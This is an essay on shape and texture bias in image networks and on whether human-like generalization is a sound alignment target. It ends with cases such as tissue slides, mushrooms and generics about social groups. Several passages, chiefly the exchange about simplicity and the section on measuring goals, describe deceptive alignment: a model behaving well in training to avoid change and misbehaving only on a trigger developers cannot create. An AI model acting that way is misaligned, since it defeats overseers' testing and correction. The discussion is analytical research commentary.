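A method that raises a network's cue-conflict score usually changes several other things about the network, so comparing many networks gives a better idea of whether the preference for shape itself goes with better generalization. Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, because networks with different designs might generalize differently for reasons unrelated to shape. They tested the networks on ordinary photographs, damaged or unusually difficult photographs, sketches and artistic renditions, and adversarial attacks, which change a picture in ways too small for people to notice but calculated to make the network fail.

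On ordinary photographs, a stronger preference for texture correlated strongly with higher accuracy. This makes sense when the test and training photographs come from the same sources. Fur is then a reliable sign of a cat, so a network that ignores it loses useful evidence.

In the other tests, a higher cue-conflict score among networks that had not trained against attacks correlated moderately with better recognition of sketches and renditions, but not of damaged photographs. Other networks had undergone adversarial training, in which they learn from pictures altered by an attack. Among these, those with scores near 50% did best on renditions and resisted attacks best. Gavrikov and Keuper also examined two other biases that distinguish networks from people, both concerning the fineness of the detail they use. None of the three biases could explain generalization as a whole.

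#### Sketches and dog breeds

Whether a preference for shape helps depends partly on what the network has to recognise. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard network with one whose filters cover a wider area of the picture, which encourages it to use shape. After training on ImageNet, they fitted only the final layer of each network to each new collection of images.

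| Pictures | Standard network | Network that favours shape |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 45.0% |

The network that favours shape gained a few points on most image collections but lost 26.5 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether a collection suits such a network. Their method smooths away the surface detail in each picture and measures how much of the original structure is left, on a scale where 1 means no change. Sketches score 0.999 and dogs 0.699. The score is useful as a warning but doesn't predict losses precisely, because the texture collection scores 0.709, almost the same as the dogs, and the network lost nothing there.

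### Was the score too noisy?

One reply to Gavrikov and Keuper is that the cue-conflict score is too poor a measure to reveal the benefits of using shape. Kim and colleagues point out that it leads to opposite conclusions in different comparisons. Networks that prefer texture tend to have higher ImageNet accuracy when the networks compared differ only in training, but those that prefer shape tend to have higher accuracy when the networks differ only in design. On their own test, which shows shape and texture in separate pictures, networks that preferred shape tended to be more accurate in both comparisons. Networks that were better at recognising either cue also tended to be more accurate.

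Noise alone cannot explain what Gavrikov and Keuper found. Random measurement errors usually weaken a correlation, but they do not turn a positive relationship into a strong negative one, so the score would have to be systematically wrong to produce that result.

Adversarial training may be one source of such an error. Kim and colleagues found that it raised the cue-conflict score more than methods designed to encourage the use of shape did. But on their own test, adversarially trained networks were no better at recognising shapes or textures. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. If a comparison included enough of these networks, a preference for shape would look harmful even if adversarial training caused the lower accuracy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in Hermann and colleagues' table had no adversarial training and also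 lost accuracy as their scores rose.

Kim and colleagues compared accuracy only on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so their result does not address the finding about damaged pictures and attacks. Their test categories also come from ImageNet. A network that is better at ImageNet in general should be better at recognising both hourglasses and strawberries, so we should expect part of the link between accuracy and the two abilities. The link between accuracy and the *preference* for shape is more informative, since a general improvement need not favour one cue over the other.

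The reply therefore weakens the case that a preference for shape does harm, but it does not establish that the preference brings wide benefits.

#### Resistance to attacks

The evidence for a benefit is somewhat better for adversarial attacks. Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 144 networks on 105 measures, including how closely their behaviour and internal activity matched those of people or animals. On average, human-like behaviour explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy under the weakest attack and practically none under the strongest. But a few individual measures were better predictors, and measures based on cue-conflict pictures were among those most clearly linked to resisting the strongest attack.

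Here too, adversarial training could explain the link. Hoak and colleagues included adversarially trained networks, and this training both protects against attacks and raises the cue-conflict score. Resistance to attacks and the cue-conflict score would then be correlated even if a preference for shape did nothing to protect a network. Repeating the analysis without these networks would show how much of the correlation remains.

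Lu and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they changed the training and measured the effect. Under the strongest version of one common attack, accuracy was 39% after the developmental diet and 11% after ordinary training. On pictures with severe noise, blur or bad weather, accuracy was about twice as high after the diet. Contrast again contributed most. However, a network that learned from pictures without faint waves has also learned to do without faint detail, which many attacks rely on. It might resist them for that reason, with its preference for shape as a side effect. The experiment shows that the diet helps, but not whether the preference for shape is the reason.

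### Human-likeness between two kinds of training

A preference for shape is only one way in which a network can resemble people, and training that increases one resemblance may reduce another. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, studied this by mixing two kinds of training. Discriminative training teaches a network which label goes with a picture. Generative training teaches it what pictures are like, so that it gives a high probability to a realistic picture and a low one to a jumble. The two fit together because, for a picture *x* and a label *y*,

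log P(*x*, *y*) = log P(*y* | *x*) + log P(*x*)

The first term on the right is the discriminative part, and the second is the generative part. The researchers trained networks with the same design, varying the weight of the generative part from 0 to 1. They compared the networks with people in six ways, including how they judged glossiness, how uncertain they were about ambiguous pictures, and which parts of a picture they relied on.

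On all six measures, a mix of discriminative and generative training matched people more closely than either alone. The best weight was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of a picture as people, about 0.8 for matching their uncertainty, and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the other four.

The cue-conflict score rose steadily with the generative weight, to about 70% in the best mixed networks, rather than peaking in the middle. Chang Ortega and colleagues still place the closest match to people in the middle, because they also consider how accurately a network recognises the pictures. They suggest that generative training encourages the use of shape because a realistic picture has to be coherent as a whole, while a patch of fur may be enough to get the label right.

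Anyone who chose the training mixture with the highest cue-conflict score would therefore miss the one whose network relies most on the same parts of a picture as people do. At least for these networks, different measures of human-likeness give different rankings. Chang Ortega and colleagues also warn that a human-like network may reproduce human errors and is not guaranteed to be robust.

### When the score becomes the target

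The cue-conflict score is an easily measured proxy for what researchers mostly want, which is networks that recognise things by their overall form and keep working in unfamiliar conditions. A high score may be a fair sign of this in a network that wasn't trained to score well. But once researchers choose their training methods by the score, they will favour anything that raises it. A network can score higher by getting better at recognising form, which is the ability they wanted, but also by getting worse at recognising texture or by getting used to the look of style-transfer pictures. Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the general problem that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

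Training on repainted photographs produces one of the highest cue-conflict scores of any method, but a network trained this way recognised only 14% of the hidden shapes, and this kind of training did little to improve performance on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues. Kihara and colleagues tested a network trained on a mixture of repainted and ordinary photographs, and it did worse than the basic network on 12 of their 19 other tasks. They attribute this to the similarity between the training pictures and the cue-conflict test. The training did improve recognition of sketches by 7 points, more than any other method they compared, so it taught the network something about shape, but much less than its cue-conflict score of 81% suggests.

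Even a high score achieved without repainted pictures may depend partly on the choice of test. Wolff and colleagues (2026), cited by Chang Ortega and colleagues, found that filtering fine detail out of the pictures given to an ordinary classifier can reproduce part of generative models' advantage in preferring shape. The filtering reduces the texture the classifier receives but teaches it nothing new about shape.

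The best way to judge a method is by tests that were not used to design it. Lu and colleagues tried many settings of their developmental diet and picked three versions partly by their cue-conflict scores, so high scores on that test partly reflect the selection. They did not use IllusionBench to choose the settings, so the rise from 9% to 36% on its hidden shapes is better evidence that their network learned to use overall form than the rise from 34% to 90% on the cue-conflict test.

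## The argument for human-like generalization as an alignment target

Training can make image networks rely more on shape, though the benefits for their other abilities are uneven. Some researchers hope this kind of work will lead to AI systems that extend instructions and examples as people do. Such systems might do what people intend even in cases nobody thought to mention. That would make human-like generalization an alignment target, a property developers aim to give a model so that it acts as people intend. But "human-like generalization" covers at least three different targets.

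### Three targets under one name

Suppose a forager photographs a mushroom that an expert has told him is safe to eat. He gives an AI system twelve more photographs from his walk and asks it to mark the ones "like this". Six show the same species in unpolluted woodland, and two show it on the waste heap of an old mine, where mushrooms can take up toxic metals. The other four show a poisonous species with almost the same shape and colour.

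If the forager sorted the photographs himself, he would mark all twelve, because he can't tell the two species apart. A model that generalizes as people actually do would make the same mistake. He is asking the model because he thinks it knows more about mushrooms than he does, so he expects it to mark eight. He had never thought about the mine, but if somebody told him about the metals, he would want the model to mark only six.

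Charlie Steiner drew a similar distinction in the comments on *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022), a talk posted on the AI Alignment Forum. Steiner wants an AI system that can handle situations he would struggle to understand, and that sometimes makes decisions as he wants them made rather than as he makes them. He also points out a difficulty, which is that developers who extrapolate from a person instead of copying them can do so in more than one way. On reflection, the forager might accept a little metal in his dinner, or he might give up wild mushrooms.

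What people want can also change while they use the system. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that human intentions are not always well formed or fixed, and that the information an AI system provides can influence them. For example, a model that tells the forager about the metals changes the wishes it is supposed to carry out.

The shape bias experiments concern only the first target, how people actually generalize. To study the second, researchers would have to ask people what they expect a model to do. To study the third, they would have to give people relevant information and time to think before asking. In many ordinary tasks, such as finding photographs that contain a dog, all three targets lead to the same answer, so copying how people generalize is a reasonable shortcut.

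### The argument

The case for giving models human-like inductive biases rests on five claims:

1. Instructions and examples do not settle everything a person wants.
2. People count on whoever helps them to fill the gap as they would themselves.
3. A model with the same inductive biases as people would fill it as they meant.
4. Giving a model a human-like bias in perception is a step towards giving it human-like goals and values, or at least evidence that this is possible.
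5. Researchers can measure how closely a model's generalizations match people's, and can train it to match them better.

The fourth claim is necessary for someone who worries about what powerful AI systems will try to achieve, but not for someone who only wants better photo search.

### Instructions leave gaps

The gap follows from counting. In the example of the 16 toys, 64 possible meanings of "dax" remained even after the child had learned whether each of ten toys was a dax. Developers of language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. Ilievski and colleagues point out that no simple formula captures what people want from such a model, so developers train it on a substitute, such as predicting the next word, and then add human feedback. The resulting generalizations may not match what people expect.

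A model can narrow down what a word means by asking questions, but its inductive biases still determine which questions it asks. With 16 toys, six more answers would settle the meaning of "dax". But if objects differed in 20 yes-or-no properties instead of four, there would be about a million possible objects, and a model with no preference among meanings would have to ask about each one. A useful assistant asks only about doubtful cases, and it has to generalize from what it already knows to recognise which cases are doubtful.

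A deeper objection is that the person giving the instructions may have no unstated wish. The forager had no opinion about mushrooms from the mine until somebody raised the subject. In such cases it is misleading to say that the model failed to work out what he wanted. But it still has to mark those two photographs or leave them unmarked, so something other than his instructions will determine which it does.

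### Do people count on others to think alike?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a sixteenth-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. Both know the same materials well, but they represent the world so differently that if they watched an experiment together, they would have great trouble generalizing the result in the same way. The alchemist would therefore learn little from the chemist's examples.

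Everyday communication is easier because people share many assumptions. A parent who holds up a cup and says "cup" does not explain that the word applies to things of the same shape, whatever their colour. The toddler will probably go by shape anyway, and if not, will soon learn to.

However, people also adjust their expectations to whoever is helping them. They don't expect a dog to understand "fetch the other one" as a colleague would. And they often consult an expert, as the forager did about his mushrooms, because the expert generalizes differently than they do.

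A model that generalizes differently from people can catch mistakes they miss, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Suppose a doctor and a model each miss one tumour in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only one in a hundred. If the model generalizes exactly as the doctor does, they will both miss the same one in ten, and the second opinion adds nothing. Ilievski and colleagues describe people and machines as complementary, with people better at learning from a few examples and machines better at handling large amounts of complex data.

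Teams of people and AI systems often fail to use these differences. Ilievski and colleagues report that in many domains, such teams still do worse than the better of the two alone. When a doctor and a model disagree about which tumour a patient has, they need enough shared concepts to work out which diagnosis is wrong. So people seem to rely on their helpers to share their purposes and many of their concepts, but it is much less clear that they rely on their helpers to share every bias.

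### Would shared biases fill the gap correctly?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths offer a mathematical reason to think that shared biases help. In their model, a teacher sees a new object and describes it to a student by comparing it with things they both know, for example by saying that it is more like the cat than the truck. The student places the object according to its own sense of similarity. Let ε be the share of such comparisons on which teacher and student disagree. Each comparison then carries

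C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of information, and the number of comparisons the student needs is proportional to 1/C.

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Information in each comparison | Comparisons needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 25% | 0.19 bits | 5.3 |
| 50% | 0 bits | no number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |

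In the last row, a student that knows it disagrees nine times out of ten can reverse everything it hears. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which students with very high or very low agreement learn quickly and those in the middle learn slowly.

The researchers tested this on 491 image networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. They found the U shape when networks had to learn new categories from a few examples. They also compared the five networks whose similarity judgments correlated most with people's, the five whose judgments correlated least, and the five closest to the average. The table shows how often each group correctly classified three kinds of difficult picture.

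| Agreement with people | Photographs that fool most networks | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 60% | 62% | 48% |
| Middle five | 10% | 39% | 27% |
| Lowest five | 31% | 51% | 38% |

The networks most like people did best on all three, which supports the claim that shared biases help. But the least human-like group beat the middle group every time. All the BEiT networks, for example, agreed very little with people and still learned well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary.

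The results match the theory less closely than they appear to. In the theory, the low point comes where student and teacher disagree on half of all comparisons, but the researchers' statistical test used each network's distance from the average of the 491 networks, which need not be the same point. It also seems unlikely that BEiT networks do well by reversing human judgments. They may have learned other features that happen to work.

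Because of the U shape, Sucholutsky and Griffiths warn that making a network slightly more human-like can make it worse if its agreement with humans ends up in the middle of the range. They suggest that developers who cannot reach high agreement might do better not to try. However, the U shape comes from comparing different networks, so it does not show what would happen to a single network as its agreement rose.

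The benefit also depends on the subject matter. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured networks' agreement with people on photographs of natural objects. This agreement predicted about 20% of the variation in how well the networks learned similar photographs from one example. The link was weaker for grey pictures of clothes and weaker still for handwritten digits. They argue that human representations don't help with problems such as protein folding, where a model should match the laws of physics instead.

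#### The same biases with different information

Shared biases could also fail to produce shared conclusions, even without any difference in perception, because conclusions depend on evidence as well as biases. The forager knows that his daughter is allergic to one kind of mushroom and that she is coming to dinner. A model with exactly his biases would still get her meal wrong if he had not told it about the allergy.

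A model might also fill the gap correctly without sharing his biases. Ilievski and colleagues argue that people and AI systems can work together well as long as the results of the model's generalizations fit human concepts, even if the model reaches them by a different process. They want the process to match more closely only when a person and a system disagree and have to find out why.

A model may not even need to match people's results to be safe. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, usually on pictures designed to fool them, and most of these mistakes do little harm. A model that follows instructions and accepts correction could likewise generalize strangely in many situations without being dangerous. An argument that a model is unsafe because it generalizes unlike people must therefore also show that it does so in situations it actually encounters, and that its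 strange answers there are harmful.

### From shapes to values

Some conjecture that a model with human-like biases in one task will generalize in human-like ways in others, and that the same holds for machine-like biases. This claim would connect toddlers' word learning to the larger worries about AI, but it has the least support of any in the argument. Even its supporters offer it as an intuition and admit that they do not yet know how it would solve any problem in alignment.

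A small research agenda is based on a similar hope. According to *Human inductive biases*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, people learn trust, honesty and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction). If researchers understood how, they might get AI systems to learn these things too. The entry estimates that the equivalent of four people work on the agenda full time. The first result it lists is about how networks judge the similarity of pictures, which is only distantly related to learning honesty.

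#### Transfer within perception

If human-like biases spread from one task to another, they should spread most easily between tasks that use the same pictures. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*. In one task, 91 people delivered pictures of objects as gifts to two dinosaurs and had to work out from feedback what each dinosaur liked. For instance, one might like metal things and the other everything else. In another task, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to earn points. No picture appeared twice, so people had to generalize every time.

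The researchers gave the same tasks to simple learning programs that used the internal representations of 86 networks. All but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. The researchers then looked at networks that other teams had made more human-like by three methods. None of the methods consistently improved the predictions, and one tended to make them worse.

Two of the methods improved the networks' own accuracy on average, so a network can get better at a task without doing it more the way people do. Demircan and colleagues tested only three methods, and later ones may transfer better. But if human-likeness does not reliably carry over from judging pictures to learning about them, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to honesty.

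#### The exchange about simplicity

The talk by evhub uses shape and colour to illustrate a much more serious problem, deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has some aim other than helping, and behaves well in training only to get through it unchanged. During training, it behaves like a model whose aim really is to help. As with the apples and pears, the training examples don't distinguish the two, so inductive biases help determine which one developers get.

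*How likely is deceptive alignment?* gives the example of a network that learns to separate two classes that differ in both shape and colour. When it is then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped, it always classifies them by colour. The talk attributes this to colour being simpler and easier for the training process to find.

The commenter TurnTrout replied that the training data matter more than what is easy to learn. On this view, networks go by texture because training programs show them such small crops of each photograph that no shape is left to learn, and networks that see larger crops reliably go by shape. TurnTrout added that a system modelled on primate vision had also gone by texture, which suggests that the design of ordinary networks is not the cause. The experiments by Hermann and colleagues support only a weaker version of the claim about cropping, since their networks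 still mostly went by texture when trained without random cropping.

In response, evhub argued that it makes no sense to ask whether data or inductive biases matter more, because changing either one can change what a network learns. evhub also expects people and networks to share most of their biases already, because both generalize well in the real world, and a learner can only do so if it prefers simple explanations. But this shared preference does not produce shared goals. Even if people and AI systems shared 99% of their biases, those might be just the ones any successful learner needs, and the values people care about might depend on the remaining 1%.

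The 99% figure is only an illustration, and nobody knows how to count biases. Still, the argument shows a weakness in using the shape bias as evidence about values. Many successful learners could pick up a preference for shape, since shape is a good guide to what most objects are. A network that acquires it might only have learned something about objects. Evidence about values would have to come from a human bias that a capable learner could easily lack.

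#### Are perception and dispositions the same kind of thing?

Researchers who study scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, have also questioned whether work on inductive biases can help them. One objection is that this work deals with much simpler things, such as whether a network relies more on colour than on shape when it classifies a picture, whereas scheming involves goals, plans and an understanding of one's own situation. Some who want a science of how models generalize agree, and avoid the term "inductive bias" for this reason. They still borrow ideas from the older research, which may carry over even if none of its particular results do. One such idea is that a network more easily learns a behaviour when it already has most of the machinery for it.

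Narrow training can change a model's behaviour far more broadly than its developers intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained to misbehave in one narrow task starts to misbehave in unrelated ones.

#### Do parents understand their children's biases?

Parents reliably raise children who have roughly human values. Some alignment researchers find this encouraging and argue that parents succeed because they understand children's inductive biases well. Suppose a boy scowls when his father tells him to tidy his room, then does it and gets a snack. The father cannot look inside his son's brain, but he knows how children generalize, so he can predict that the boy will not tidy up once nobody is there to reward him. If people can learn this about children, developers might be able to learn it about AI systems.

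Others reply that parents deserve little of the credit. They argue that children copy adults who aren't even paying attention to them, share their parents' genes and grow up in similar surroundings, so most would end up with values like their parents' even if nobody tried to teach them any. One sceptic guesses that if you paid parents to raise children who love playing the piano, perhaps 35% of the children would, compared with 3% otherwise. That would be a real effect, but it would still leave out most of the children. These numbers are invented, and neither side offers data.

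Those who credit parental understanding now accept that deliberate parenting may not be the main factor, but they point out that developers control much more than parents do. Developers choose what a model is rewarded for and how it learns, whereas parents have to work with the rewards that evolution built into their children.

If the sceptics are right that children turn out well mainly because they are born with the same biases as their parents, then shared biases matter a great deal, as the argument for human-like generalization requires. But a language model does not inherit those biases. Putting it in a human environment will not be enough, because a learner cannot learn from its environment without some existing way of drawing lessons from events. Developers would have to supply that themselves, and they do not know what it consists of.

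### Measuring and training the match

Researchers have shown that they can measure and increase how closely vision models agree with people. The best example is *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), a paper in *Nature* that uses the odd-one-out task, in which the goal is to pick the one picture out of three that does not belong. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most image networks pick the cat because they rely on features like the colour and texture of the background.

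To get a network's answer, the researchers calculate how similar it finds each pair of pictures. They then turn the three similarities into probabilities:

q(*a*, *b*) = exp(S_*ab*) / (exp(S_*ij*) + exp(S_*ik*) + exp(S_*jk*))

Here S_*ab* is the similarity of one pair, and the sum in the denominator covers all three pairs. Suppose a network gives the fox and the cat a similarity of 2, the fox and the starfish 1, and the starfish and the cat 0. The probabilities that each pair belongs together are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the starfish is most likely the odd one out.

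The largest collection of human answers covers only 1,854 pictures, too few to retrain a large network without spoiling its other abilities. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore worked in three steps. They first adjusted the output of an existing network until it predicted the human answers, including how uncertain people were. Next, they used this teacher to answer ten million odd-one-out questions about ImageNet photographs. Finally, they trained other networks to reduce the mismatch between the teacher's probabilities *p* and their own probabilities *q*:

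D = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*)

The mismatch, D, is zero when the teacher and student agree. If the teacher gave the probabilities above and a student swapped the first two, so that it favoured the cat as the odd one out, D would be 0.42. Training changes the student's weights to reduce D.

To test the results, the researchers collected new human judgments at three levels of abstraction. The table shows how often the networks gave the same answer as most people. Guessing would match 33% of the time.

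| Type of question | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Subtle differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one category and one of another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

On the broadest questions, one of the original networks did barely better than guessing. After training, the networks agreed with the majority of people more often than individual people agreed with one another. They also became uncertain about the same questions as people. The correlation between a network's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5 on these questions.

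The training also raised accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons where networks had to learn each category from a single labelled picture. On photographs that most networks misclassify, every network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. This is stronger evidence that human-like biases help than a comparison of existing networks would be, because the researchers changed the networks and measured the effect. But the gains may have come from learning useful facts about categories, such as that lizards are animals, in which case any good source of those facts would have worked as well.

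#### Which measure, and whose judgments?

Networks that match people on one measure do not always match them on another. In Demircan and colleagues' learning tasks, the networks that predicted people's choices well also tended to match people's odd-one-out answers, with a correlation of 0.54. The correlation was only 0.35 with another set of similarity judgments, and there was none with a third task. It was −0.48 with a measure of whether networks use the same parts of a picture as people do, so networks that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. A developer who wants a "more human-like" network therefore has to specify which human behavior it should match.

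The measures also average over people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that the average of a large group may not represent anyone in it. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that representations may vary between individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable, since human judgment has its own flaws.

#### Goals are harder to measure

Unlike an image network sorting a fox and a starfish, a model with goals of its own might have reason to hide how it would behave. A good score on a test of its values would then mean little. One commenter on the talk asked why developers could not catch such a model by testing it in situations unlike its training. evhub answered that the model could wait for a situation that it can recognise but developers can't create. For example, it might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of some enormous number. The model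 could check the factors by multiplying them, but developers who can't find them can't run the test.

This is an extreme case, and it assumes a model that is already deceptive. But it shows why the success with pictures does not establish that researchers could measure human-like goals, let alone train models to have them.

### How much of the argument stands

The first and last of the five claims are well supported, provided the last is limited to vision. Instructions leave gaps, and researchers can make networks judge pictures more as people do. People count on each other to share many concepts, though they often want help from someone who sees more than they do. The evidence that shared biases help to fill the gaps is encouraging for image recognition, but it also shows that networks unlike people can do well and that making a network partly resemble people may not improve it.

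It remains a conjecture that human-like generalization in perception extends to goals and values. In the closest test so far, human-like biases did not transfer consistently from judging pictures to learning about them. A more direct test would train two copies of a model, only one of them to share people's perceptual biases, and then give both the same incomplete instructions about how to treat someone's money or private messages. If the copy with those biases did what people meant more often, that would be the first real support for the conjecture.

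Without that step, a modest case remains for human-like biases in tasks where the user's own judgment defines the right answer, such as naming things or searching a family's photographs. The forager's request is not such a task, because he would put the poisonous mushrooms in the basket if he relied on his own judgment.

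## Where human-like generalization would be a mistake

Many tasks, such as identifying poisonous mushrooms, have a right answer that does not depend on what the user thinks. In some of these tasks, people's usual ways of generalizing lead to wrong answers. A model that copied people there would also be wrong, even though its behavior would be predictable.

### When surface pattern carries the answer

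If a recycling plant uses a camera to sort old textiles by fabric, the model should go by the weave and ignore each item's shape. A cotton shirt belongs with a cotton curtain, not with a polyester shirt, though someone new to the job might put all the shirts together. Satellite images of land are similar, and the networks that Burgert and colleagues trained on them relied mostly on texture.

A slide of bowel tissue has no overall outline that identifies it. The type of tissue shows in how the cells are arranged, a pattern that repeats across the picture. Programs can detect this pattern without information about overall form. One technique, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with the points around it and records which are brighter. *Clinical Feasibility of Low-Magnification Fluorescence Imaging for Breast Cancer Margin Detection* (2026) uses 12 points on a circle with a radius of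 three pixels and reduces each patch of breast tissue to 14 numbers. According to *FLEX-LBP* (2026), Kather and colleagues combined several such measures in 2016 and reached 87.4% accuracy on bowel tissue without using colour.

Colour helps too, because the usual stain gives different tissues different colours. But the colours also vary between laboratories, scanners and batches of stain. If most of the tumour slides in a collection came from one hospital with a deeper pink stain, a network could learn that deep pink means tumour, and it would fail on slides from elsewhere.

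#### A shortcut through shading

Networks can also miss the fine pattern when it is the better guide. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) treated each picture as a sum of waves, as Lu and colleagues did for their developmental diet. But they deleted the broadest waves, which carry shading and camera effects, from both the training and test pictures, and kept the narrow ones that carry fine detail.

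Accuracy rose by up to 10% on tissue slides, fabrics and ground surfaces. On bowel tissue, ResNet-50 improved from 84% to 88%. A model made for tissue slides, with more than ten times as many weights, reached 90%. On a standard collection of everyday objects, the gain was only 0.6%. The ordinary networks had evidently been using shading as a shortcut. Artificial fog, which mostly alters the broad waves, lowered their accuracy by up to 70%. Deleting those waves improved accuracy in fog by up to 40%.

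In another test, the researchers deleted waves from the test pictures only. When they removed the lowest component, ResNet-50's accuracy on bowel tissue fell by 24%. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the improvement after retraining, because the lowest component is the picture's average colour, and a picture without it is unlike anything in the training set.

Networks that had learned to rely on fine detail became more sensitive to blur. On satellite and galaxy images, deleting the broad waves, which carry the coarse information, lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, so that information was partly useful there.

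Training networks for tissue slides to prefer shape could easily make them worse. The developmental diet begins with blurred pictures, which hide the fine pattern but keep the shading. Lu and colleagues tried it on everyday objects, so we can't tell from their results how it would affect these networks.

#### Moles and coloured patches

Dermatologists judge a suspicious mole partly by its asymmetry, border and colour. Reimers (2021), in *Conditional Dependence Tests Reveal the Usage of ABCD Rule Features*, tested whether image classifiers use the same features. The method checks whether a network's answers still vary with a feature among lesions with the same diagnosis. For melanoma, the classifiers used asymmetry and border, both aspects of shape, but not the colour feature that dermatologists consider relevant. *Revisiting the Shape-Bias in Dermoscopy* (2022) argues that preferring shape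 alone is too narrow an aim for such images, because texture and colour also matter.

The classifiers had also learned to associate coloured patches with ordinary moles, because the two appeared together in one collection of photographs. They might therefore miss a melanoma photographed next to a patch. A person would know that the patch is not part of the skin and ignore it. People's knowledge of what belongs to the lesion would be worth copying here, but not a toddler's preference for shape.

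For all these pictures, the model should use whatever cues predict the diagnosis or material in new places. Developers can only find out which cues do this by testing the model on pictures from clinics, cameras and laboratories that supplied none of the training data.

### Same shape, different kind

A toddler who learns the word "hammer" from a steel hammer will probably use it for a foam one too. Adults also call the toy a hammer, but an adult who asks a household robot for a hammer to hang a picture does not want the foam one. The robot should bring the steel hammer, or say that it can only find a toy.

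Toddlers first guess that a new name applies to things of the same shape, but adults revise that guess when they know what a thing is for. A model that matched three-year-olds perfectly would extend a new name for a birthday cake to a top hat, which would be wrong for almost every adult user. It might still be useful in a picture-book app that has to anticipate toddlers' mistakes. A developer has to decide whether to match toddlers or adults, and which adults, since experience and language also affect what people attend to.

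Even an adult's judgment of likeness is not good enough for telling poisonous mushrooms from edible lookalikes. If one in 50 mushrooms with a certain appearance is poisonous, the rule "it looks the same, so it is the same" is right 98% of the time, which would be excellent for labelling photographs. But if eating a poisonous mushroom is 1,000 times as bad as throwing away an edible one, eating is only worth the risk when the chance of poison is below 1 in 1,001. A model should therefore not call any of these mushrooms safe until it has better evidence than their appearance.

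### Generalizing about people

Psychological essentialism is the tendency to assume that members of a category share a hidden nature that causes their visible traits. The psychologist Susan Gelman has studied it extensively in children. The assumption works reasonably well for tigers, which grow up striped wherever they live, but much less well for nationalities or professions.

Ordinary sentences can encourage overgeneralization. A generic is a sentence about a kind as a whole, such as "Ducks lay eggs", with no "all" or "some". *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?* (2024) describes how people accept generics on evidence about only some members of a group, but interpret them as applying to all members.

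Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, use a formula that Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's judgments in 2022:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 to 3. P is how likely they think a member of the kind is to have the trait, from 0 to 100. C is how strongly the trait indicates that kind rather than others, from −3 to 3.

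Suppose one in ten members of an immigrant group runs a market stall, and most stallholders in town belong to the group. With P at 10 and C at 2, the score for "They run market stalls" is 0.71, so people would tend to accept it. If the trait were no more typical of this group than of others, C would be 0 and the score would be −1.41. The formula comes from sentences like the one about ducks and may not carry over exactly to groups of people. If it does, a listener who applies the accepted sentence to every member will be wrong about nine out of ten.

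#### What children conclude from a generic

Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 American children aged four to nine about an invented people, the Vawnsies. Some children heard generic statements about biological traits, such as having freckles on their feet, and others heard about cultural ones, such as thinking that stones can come alive. When the children heard that a particular person had one of these traits, they agreed 87% of the time that the person had it because they were a Vawnsie.

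The researchers also asked about a baby born to a Vawnsie mother but raised by an American woman. Six- and seven-year-olds expected the baby to develop the biological traits 69% of the time and the cultural ones 23% of the time. Four- and five-year-olds did not distinguish between the two kinds of trait and expected the baby to have them only 38% of the time. The generics had led children of every age to associate the traits with the group, but the youngest mostly attributed them to upbringing.

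Earlier experiments had found that generics increase essentialist reasoning, and children may treat some real groups differently from invented ones. *Gender essentialism in transgender and cisgender children* (Gülgöz, DeMeules and colleagues, 2019) used a similar test and found that children expected a baby's sex at birth to predict its later preferences for things associated with boys or girls. Transgender children expected this too, although their own preferences often differed from what their sex at birth would suggest.

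Such beliefs can do harm. *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias* reports an experiment with 48 Jewish Israeli six-year-olds, some of whom heard a story that presented being Jewish or Arab as inherited and unchanging. The researchers concluded that this way of thinking increases bias between ethnic groups, though only 16 children heard each version of the story.

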